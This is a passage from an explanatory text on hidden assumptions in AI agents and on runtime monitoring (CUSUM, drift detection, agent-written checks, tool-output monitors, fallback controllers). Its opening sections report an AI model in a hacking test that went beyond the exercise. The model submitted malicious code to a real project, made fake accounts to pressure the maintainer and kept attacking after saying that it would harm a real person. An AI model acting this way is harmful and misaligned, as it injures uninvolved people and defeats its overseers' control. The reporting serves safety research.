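The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used this approach after a serious incident. In July 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard for such tests at the time, and that Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took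 actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggested that the model simply had a false belief about its situation and would have stopped if it had known the truth.

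*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the incident. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the full record of a model's work with a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added as many as 16 clarifications, indicating in different ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it direct questions. A simulator supplied all the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

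The clarifications changed the answers. With about four of them, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But they did not change the behavior. With all 16 in place, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. (By the calculation used earlier for the quiet trading days, 25 runs without a stop are compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 11%.)

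This matches the second row of the table. If the attack had depended on the belief that the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it in at least some runs. The simple explanation is probably wrong, or at least incomplete. A developer who had only asked the model about the target would have found its answer reassuring and wrongly predicted its behavior.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued it.

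### Other explanations for the result

The answers and the actions came from the same summary but at different times. Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the 25 runs with all the clarifications and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn. As the attack went on, the model increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. The correction may therefore have worn off, in which case the later actions could still have depended on the old belief.

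New evidence doesn't seem to explain this change. The researchers had another model judge whether what Mythos 5 had seen since the summary supported a connection between the maintainer and the exercise. The model judged that the evidence pointed against a connection in 18 of the 25 runs, pointed neither way in six, and supported a connection in only one.

The attack may instead have influenced the belief. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from signs of an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was itself an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models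 for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They call their evidence for this cause indirect because they do not know how Anthropic trained the model.

Alternatively, the model may have had the right belief but not used it. A model asked directly about harm will consider it, but one working on a hard technical task may not. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained any written reasoning about harm to real people. Similarly, an agent could know that the stockpile agency has left, say so when asked, and keep buying because nothing in its routine prompts it to consider that fact.

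Mythos 5 may also have suspected, correctly, that the replay was a simulation in which it could not hurt anyone. It raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 9% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that this suspicion explains the result, though the model may not have written down every suspicion. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it discussed the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

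The results also depended on how the question was asked, so a single question would have been a poor measure of what a model believed. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between answers and behavior. In another version, each model investigated for several turns before answering. Mythos 5 always concluded that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the maintainer was real.

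Adding a section that told the model not to attack did have a large effect, and the attack continued in only three of 25 runs. This suggests that the behavior depended more on instructions than on facts about the target, and that the model was probably able to abandon a plan it had begun. The three runs that continued are still worrying.

### Good behavior can rest on an assumption too

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none.

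The two models that never attacked gave different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if doing so became easier. Its good record depends on an assumption about the environment, much as the toy program's record depends on the agency.

The newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2% of runs, but when asked afterward, it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time. The newer models' restraint could come from better alignment or from the belief that someone is checking. To separate the two, a researcher could change that belief and see whether the restraint disappears, but this requires a simulation realistic enough to convince the model that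 nobody is testing it.

### The questions nobody thinks to ask

These methods, like the betting questions used to recover a world model, test only what someone has thought to ask about. Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts all concern the same unknown, and AISI knew to ask whether the maintainer was real because the incident had already happened.

Comparing an agent's answers with its actions will not expose a mistake that both rest on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. If an examiner had asked Claude whether it was in a simulation, it could have answered "yes" and acted accordingly, and the examiner would have found no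 inconsistency. The testers shared the false assumption, so they would have had to check the connection itself to discover the error.

A developer can ask the agent an open question, such as "What are you assuming?", and then test each assumption it lists by changing that condition and watching how the agent behaves. The list is easy to get, and a wrong item leads only to an unnecessary test. But this method misses any assumption the agent leaves out. GPT-4's list of the assumptions behind the pendulum formulas, for example, was incomplete.

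Yamin and colleagues' first test partly solves this problem. If an agent's actions predict outcomes better than its answers do, the agent is using something it has not mentioned, even if nobody knows what it is. In the toy market, a reviewer could compare the 100 dips the first agent bought with the 100 it skipped, although the records may not show when the agency was buying.

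## Runtime checks: whether a system notices that an assumption has failed

Even after a reviewer identifies an assumption, such as the toy program's reliance on the stockpile agency, someone has to notice when it stops being true. Some runtime checks need only one comparison, such as comparing oil's settlement price with the level at which CME would change its options model. Relations that hold only on average are harder to check. If three dips in a row fail to recover, the agency may have left, or the failures may be due to chance.

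### Adding up small deviations

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard way to detect such a change. It keeps a running total S of bad results:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

The check raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Here x_t is the latest result, measured in standard deviations from its normal average, with bad results counted as positive. The allowance k is usually half the shift the designers want to detect. The total S_t cannot go below zero, so a long run of good results cannot offset later bad ones.

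Suppose a firm runs the toy rule on many commodities that the agency supports. It normally makes $1,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,000, so x is (1,000 − profit) / 2,000. The agency then stops its support, and the firm starts losing about $1,000 a day on average, a shift of one standard deviation. The table shows ten made-up days after the break, with k = 0.5 and S starting at zero.

| Day | Profit | x | S |
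|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$2,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | $1,000 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −$3,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | −$1,000 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | $2,000 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | −$4,000 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | $0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | −$2,000 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | −$1,000 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | −$1,000 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

With h = 5, the alarm comes on day 10. This is typical, because S rises by an average of 0.5 a day after such a shift. Before the break it tended to fall by 0.5 a day, so it kept returning to zero. No single result in the table reaches three standard deviations from normal, so a check with that threshold would have raised no alarm.

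A lower threshold detects the break sooner but causes more false alarms. The software company SAS publishes the average waiting times for k = 0.5:

| Threshold h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Days to detect a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 38 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 51 |

Raising h by one delays detection of the larger shift by two days and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. Even so, a firm with 100 independent checks at h = 5 would get a false alarm about every nine days.

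CUSUM is best for small, lasting changes. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, compares a CUSUM that detects shifts in either direction with a simple limit of three standard deviations. CUSUM takes about 10 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the simple limit takes 44. The simple limit is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so engineers often use both.

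Neither can protect against a break that does all its damage at once. When the Swiss franc jumped in January 2015, a daily CUSUM would have raised an alarm that evening, hours after FXCM's customers had lost their money. CUSUM also assumes that someone knows the normal average and standard deviation, and the usual tables assume that each day's result is independent of the last. If the designers measured the standard deviation in an unusually calm regime, ordinary days in the next regime will set off the alarm.

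### Harmful and harmless changes

If the price of the toy commodity doubles to $200 and dips keep recovering, the market has changed but the program still works. A check on the price level would raise an alarm, but a check on profits would not. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues that an alarm should respond only to changes that make a model perform significantly worse.

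Their method compares the model's error rate in use with its error rate in testing. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

where L_t is a cautious low estimate of the error rate in use after t predictions, U is a cautious high estimate of the error rate in testing, and ε is the increase that the users will tolerate. In one of their simulations, 1,000 test examples gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, and ε was 5 points. A model with a measured error rate of 10% would then set off the alarm only once the low estimate passed 17.5%.

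The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%, no matter how long the model runs or how often someone checks. Ordinary statistical tests don't have this property. An analyst who repeats a 5% test every day will eventually get a false alarm, and so will anyone who runs CUSUM for long enough.

The guarantee makes detection slower. When conditions can drift, L_t estimates the average error since the model went into use, so earlier low errors can mask a recent failure. After 1,000 predictions with 10% errors, a jump to 50% would take another 231 predictions to lift the average above 17.5%, even without any margin for uncertainty. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. But a false alarm will then eventually occur, as with CUSUM. *Sequential change detection via backward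 confidence sequences* (2023) does show, for a related method, that the expected detection delay shrinks as the harm from a change grows.

People cannot always judge by eye which changes are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Moving the digit within the image looked to a person like the least harmful distortion they tried, but it was the only one that consistently reduced the network's accuracy.

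This method requires knowing whether each prediction was right. The toy firm learns this within weeks, but a company whose language model answers customers' questions may have to pay people to grade the answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many grades from a second model with a few from people. Suppose the second model marks 8% of 1,000 answers as wrong. On another 50 answers, it marks 6% as wrong and people mark 10%. The estimated error rate is 8% + (10% − 6%) = 12%. The limit on false alarms holds even if the second model grades poorly. Methods that use no human grades need assumptions about the model that are hard to verify.

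Both guarantees also require a limit on how bad a single error can be. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that financial losses may have no such limit. The toy firm could count losing trades instead, but then a loss of $34 would count the same as a loss of $1.

### Programs whose authors wrote their own checks

AI agents increasingly choose what a check measures. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested how well they choose. The agents wrote programs that carry out a task without calling a language model at every step, then revised them over repeated trials. The process kept only the new versions that did the task better.

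In some program formats, the researchers also told the agents to write down the assumptions behind each rule and add a check for each one. The instructions mentioned assumptions about what actions cost and achieve, how fast things move and what stays unaffected. At each step, a check could confirm the assumption, contradict it or give no verdict. An assumption counted as broken, and raised an alarm, after at least three contradictions if these outnumbered the confirmations.

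Cao and colleagues then froze each program and changed its environment. Separate AI sessions wrote most of the changes without seeing the programs. A program failed if it kept less than half its original score over ten runs, and a check missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of those runs. Three of the five tasks were games: Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers; Kangaroo, another arcade game; and Craftax, a survival game. The other two were adding and removing servers as demand changes, and compiling a daily report from the simulated apps of AppWorld.

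The table shows the share of failures missed for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The outcome rule raises an alarm when a program's successes fall below half their usual number. The general monitor learns the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs, much as Daikon collects patterns, and raises an alarm when a program's statistics fall outside those ranges.

| Task | Failures | Program's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
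|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Servers | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | – | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The outcome rule has an advantage here because it nearly matches the researchers' definition of failure. Still, any agent could have written it in one line, except in AppWorld, where a program cannot check whether its report is correct. More rounds of improvement helped only partly, lowering the share of missed failures from 95% to 79% and then 64% over three generations of server programs.

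### Why the checks missed so much

One Seaquest program assumed that touching a diver adds one to the number of divers on board, and it checked this whenever the submarine touched one. In one of the changed games, divers swim away from the submarine, so it never touched one and the check never ran. Rescues fell from 3.6 per run to zero, and the program raised no alarm in any of the ten runs.

The toy program could fail in the same way. Suppose it checks that each sale brings in roughly the price shown on the screen. If the price keeps falling after the program buys, it may go weeks without selling, so the check has nothing to test.

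Without changing the programs, Cao and colleagues added checks on other recorded statistics, such as how often the number of divers on board changes. When they chose statistics that had reacted to the same change in other programs, the share of failures that went undetected fell from 52% to 4% in Seaquest, from 65% to 4% for the servers (for programs by all seven models in the study) and from 48% to 20% in Kangaroo. Adding the same number of unrelated statistics made almost no difference. However, 32 statistics picked at random were enough to reduce the share to 4%, 4% and 15%, respectively.

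Recording how often each check applied also helped. Alarms based only on unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of the Seaquest failures. Counting confirmations as well reduced this to 15%, because a check that normally passes many times in each run and suddenly never applies is also a warning sign. However, the researchers chose these settings on the same data. With the settings fixed, the method missed 11% to 20% of failures in other programs written by Codex, but 48% in server programs written by six other models.

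When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged runs.

A CUSUM on the program's progress also did poorly, missing 67% of the Seaquest failures. The programs complete only about two rescues per run, which may be too few for the cumulative sum to detect a failure.

### What a missed alarm costs

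The agents could usually fix the failures their checks had missed. Cao and colleagues called the original agent back after every failure without telling it what had changed. Among failures that had raised no alarm, Codex repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the server programs and all 55 in AppWorld. These figures include programs written without checks. The average repaired Seaquest program recovered from 5% of its original performance to 81%. Two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, mostly failed to repair their server programs.

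The researchers then used the recorded runs to simulate ten-day periods in which the environment changed before day 4 and an alarm could call the agent back once. The table shows how much the program achieved over the ten days, where 1 means as much as it would have without the change.

| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
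| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer would have added only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 for the servers if the program still relied on its own checks. Part of the Seaquest loss came from false alarms. In 24 of 61 cases, the checks used up the single call before anything had changed. If those early calls had not counted against the limit, the checks would have reached 0.60.

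### Telling the agents what the checks are for

In a later experiment, Cao and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that the program would run alone, that the environment might change, and that only a failed check could call the agent back. Codex's new Seaquest programs missed 6% of failures, compared with 69% for programs written without the paragraph. In AppWorld, the figure fell from 95% to 0%.

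Codex did not get better at checking the mechanisms that its rules relied on. In Seaquest, all 16 programs written with the paragraph added a deadline for the next rescue, and none of the other 16 did. Without these deadlines, the programs that had them would have missed 70%. In AppWorld, where a program has no success count to watch, Codex compared answers that should agree, such as a filtered list and the full list filtered by the program itself. A trading program could do the same with two price feeds.

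Unlike most methods for finding hidden assumptions, a deadline can reveal that an assumption has failed even if no one had identified that assumption. But it raises an alarm only after the program has stopped succeeding, and it does not identify the cause. It also works only if the program can observe its successes soon enough. The margin formula at Interactive Brokers had no such signal, because every deposit it set on April 20 looked normal until the positions lost money.

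Three open models gained little from the paragraph and still missed 84%, 87% and 100% of failures in AppWorld. The paragraph therefore seems to have prompted Codex to use an ability it already had. Given unlabeled records afterward, Codex identified a changed environment in all 120 failing Seaquest runs it examined and in none of the 80 unchanged ones.

### How far the results reach

Cao and colleagues wrote down 120 predictions in advance, of which 69 held, 36 failed, and most of the rest were undecided. They expected Codex to still miss at least 30% of the Seaquest failures and at least half of those in AppWorld after reading the extra paragraph, but their most encouraging result contradicted this prediction.

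The exact percentages are uncertain. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in the main Seaquest experiment, including failures of programs without checks. When the researchers allowed for the small number of programs and changes, the missed share could have been as low as 40% in Seaquest and 8% in Kangaroo. Only in AppWorld was the whole range above 50%. The first AppWorld result used a definition of failure that the researchers chose after two earlier definitions produced too few failures. They then fixed that definition before repeating the test with 16 new programs, which gave the 95% figure, so the AppWorld finding is now the strongest of the five.

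The general monitor reacts to harmless changes as well as harmful ones, a fault that Podkopaev and Ramdas warn about. In Seaquest, Kangaroo and the server task, it raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. In Craftax, it raised alarms on 68% of the days when nothing had changed.

A language model reading daily summaries did worse. GLM-5.2 compared each day's server records with ten normal days and reported whether the service had changed. In 57% of the failing Codex cases, it reported a change before there was one.

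### Silent tool failures

Agents that call a language model at every step also need warnings, because a tool can fail without reporting an error. It may return an old page or a negative price in the expected format, and the agent treats it as fact. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that checks each result against patterns from normal use. For example, if a numerical field appeared in every recorded result and was always positive, the software adds a rule that it must be positive. Other rules cover missing fields, categories, the order of dates and sums that must match.

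When a result breaks a rule, the monitor still passes it to the agent, with a note that identifies the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. The agent then decides what to do.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools return faulty results. Across four models, the share of completed tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. The list of tools seems to account for the gain. In a separate test, a warning without the list was no better than no warning, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. A warning may therefore be of little use to an agent unless it also includes guidance on what to do next.

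The monitor detected about 80% of ToolMaze's hidden faults, but only about 46% of a second set, which was modeled on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen the monitor's rules. In the second set, it detected 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. It did not improve task completion in that test, because the agents finished about two-thirds of the tasks despite the faults.

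These rules also assume that the regime they came from still holds. A monitor trained on oil prices before 2020 would have flagged −$37.63 as an error. But unlike Interactive Brokers' price filter, it would have passed the price on with a suggestion to try another source. A second feed showing the same price would have been good evidence that the rule was out of date.

False alarms can still do harm when the monitor passes the result on. In 114 pairs of ToolMaze runs without faults, the monitor raised 16 false alarms. In five pairs, only the agent with the monitor succeeded, and in another five, only the agent without it did.

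### What an alarm should trigger

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose the toy firm expects one break in 1,000 trading days. Each day of delay costs it $2,000, the difference between its usual $1,000 profit and the $1,000 loss after the break. A false alarm might cost $500 if it only makes an employee look at the data, but it costs $10,000 in lost profit if it halts trading for ten days. The table combines these figures with the waiting times from SAS.

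| Threshold h | False alarms in 1,000 days | Loss before detection | Total cost at $500 per false alarm | Total cost at $10,000 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | $12,800 | $17,100 | $97,800 |
| 4 | 3.0 | $16,800 | $18,300 | $46,600 |
| 5 | 1.1 | $20,800 | $21,300 | $31,500 |
| 6 | 0.4 | $24,700 | $24,900 | $28,700 |

The lowest of these four thresholds is best if the response costs little, and the highest is best if it costs a lot. The firm could use both by having a person look at the data when S passes 3 and halting trading when it passes 6. The best choice also depends on how often breaks happen, which the firm can estimate only roughly from a record without any.

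Stopping is the simplest response, but it is not always safe. The five-second pause in E-mini trading on May 6, 2010 gave buyers time to return, but FXCM's seatbelts left customers unable to close their positions while the euro fell. If the toy program stops while it holds a contract, the firm is still exposed to price changes.

A regime break can also set off many alarms at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's self-driving taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some waited too long for an answer, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and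 technology center. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, and later announced an update to make the cars more decisive at dark signals, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. An unnecessary request delays a car by only a few seconds when it is the only one, but when there are hundreds, the delay depends on how many people are available to answer them.

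A system can switch to a simpler controller instead of stopping. In the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes, a capable but unverified controller runs the machine until the machine gets close to an unsafe state. A simple, verified controller then takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do the same job. A false alarm therefore causes some loss of performance while the backup is in control. Engineers have to decide how early to switch, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that rules that need little computation tend to be too cautious.

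A safe backup is harder to find for a trading program. Selling everything, the obvious choice, assumes that there are buyers, and funds that sold during the losses of August 2007 missed the rebound. A safer backup for the toy program might be to stop buying and sell existing holdings only with limit orders, although the program would keep losing money if the price kept falling.

The alarm can also trigger a repair. In the server task, Codex's repair sessions averaged 42 minutes. Cao and colleagues calculated that even if each session meant losing a full day of the program's work, the general monitor would still do better overall than the programs' own checks, despite triggering needless repairs. Where the program still worked, those repairs would cause a small net loss.

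A needless repair can also damage a working program. When Codex received false calls about its Seaquest programs, the average score rose slightly, but four of the 40 programs lost more than a tenth of their score. Even a justified repair may suit only the new regime. In AppWorld, 40 of the 181 programs repaired by three open models did less than half as well under the original conditions as they had before the repair, compared with one of 58 for Codex. The pre-repair version is worth keeping because old conditions can return, as when CME went back to its earlier options models after four months.
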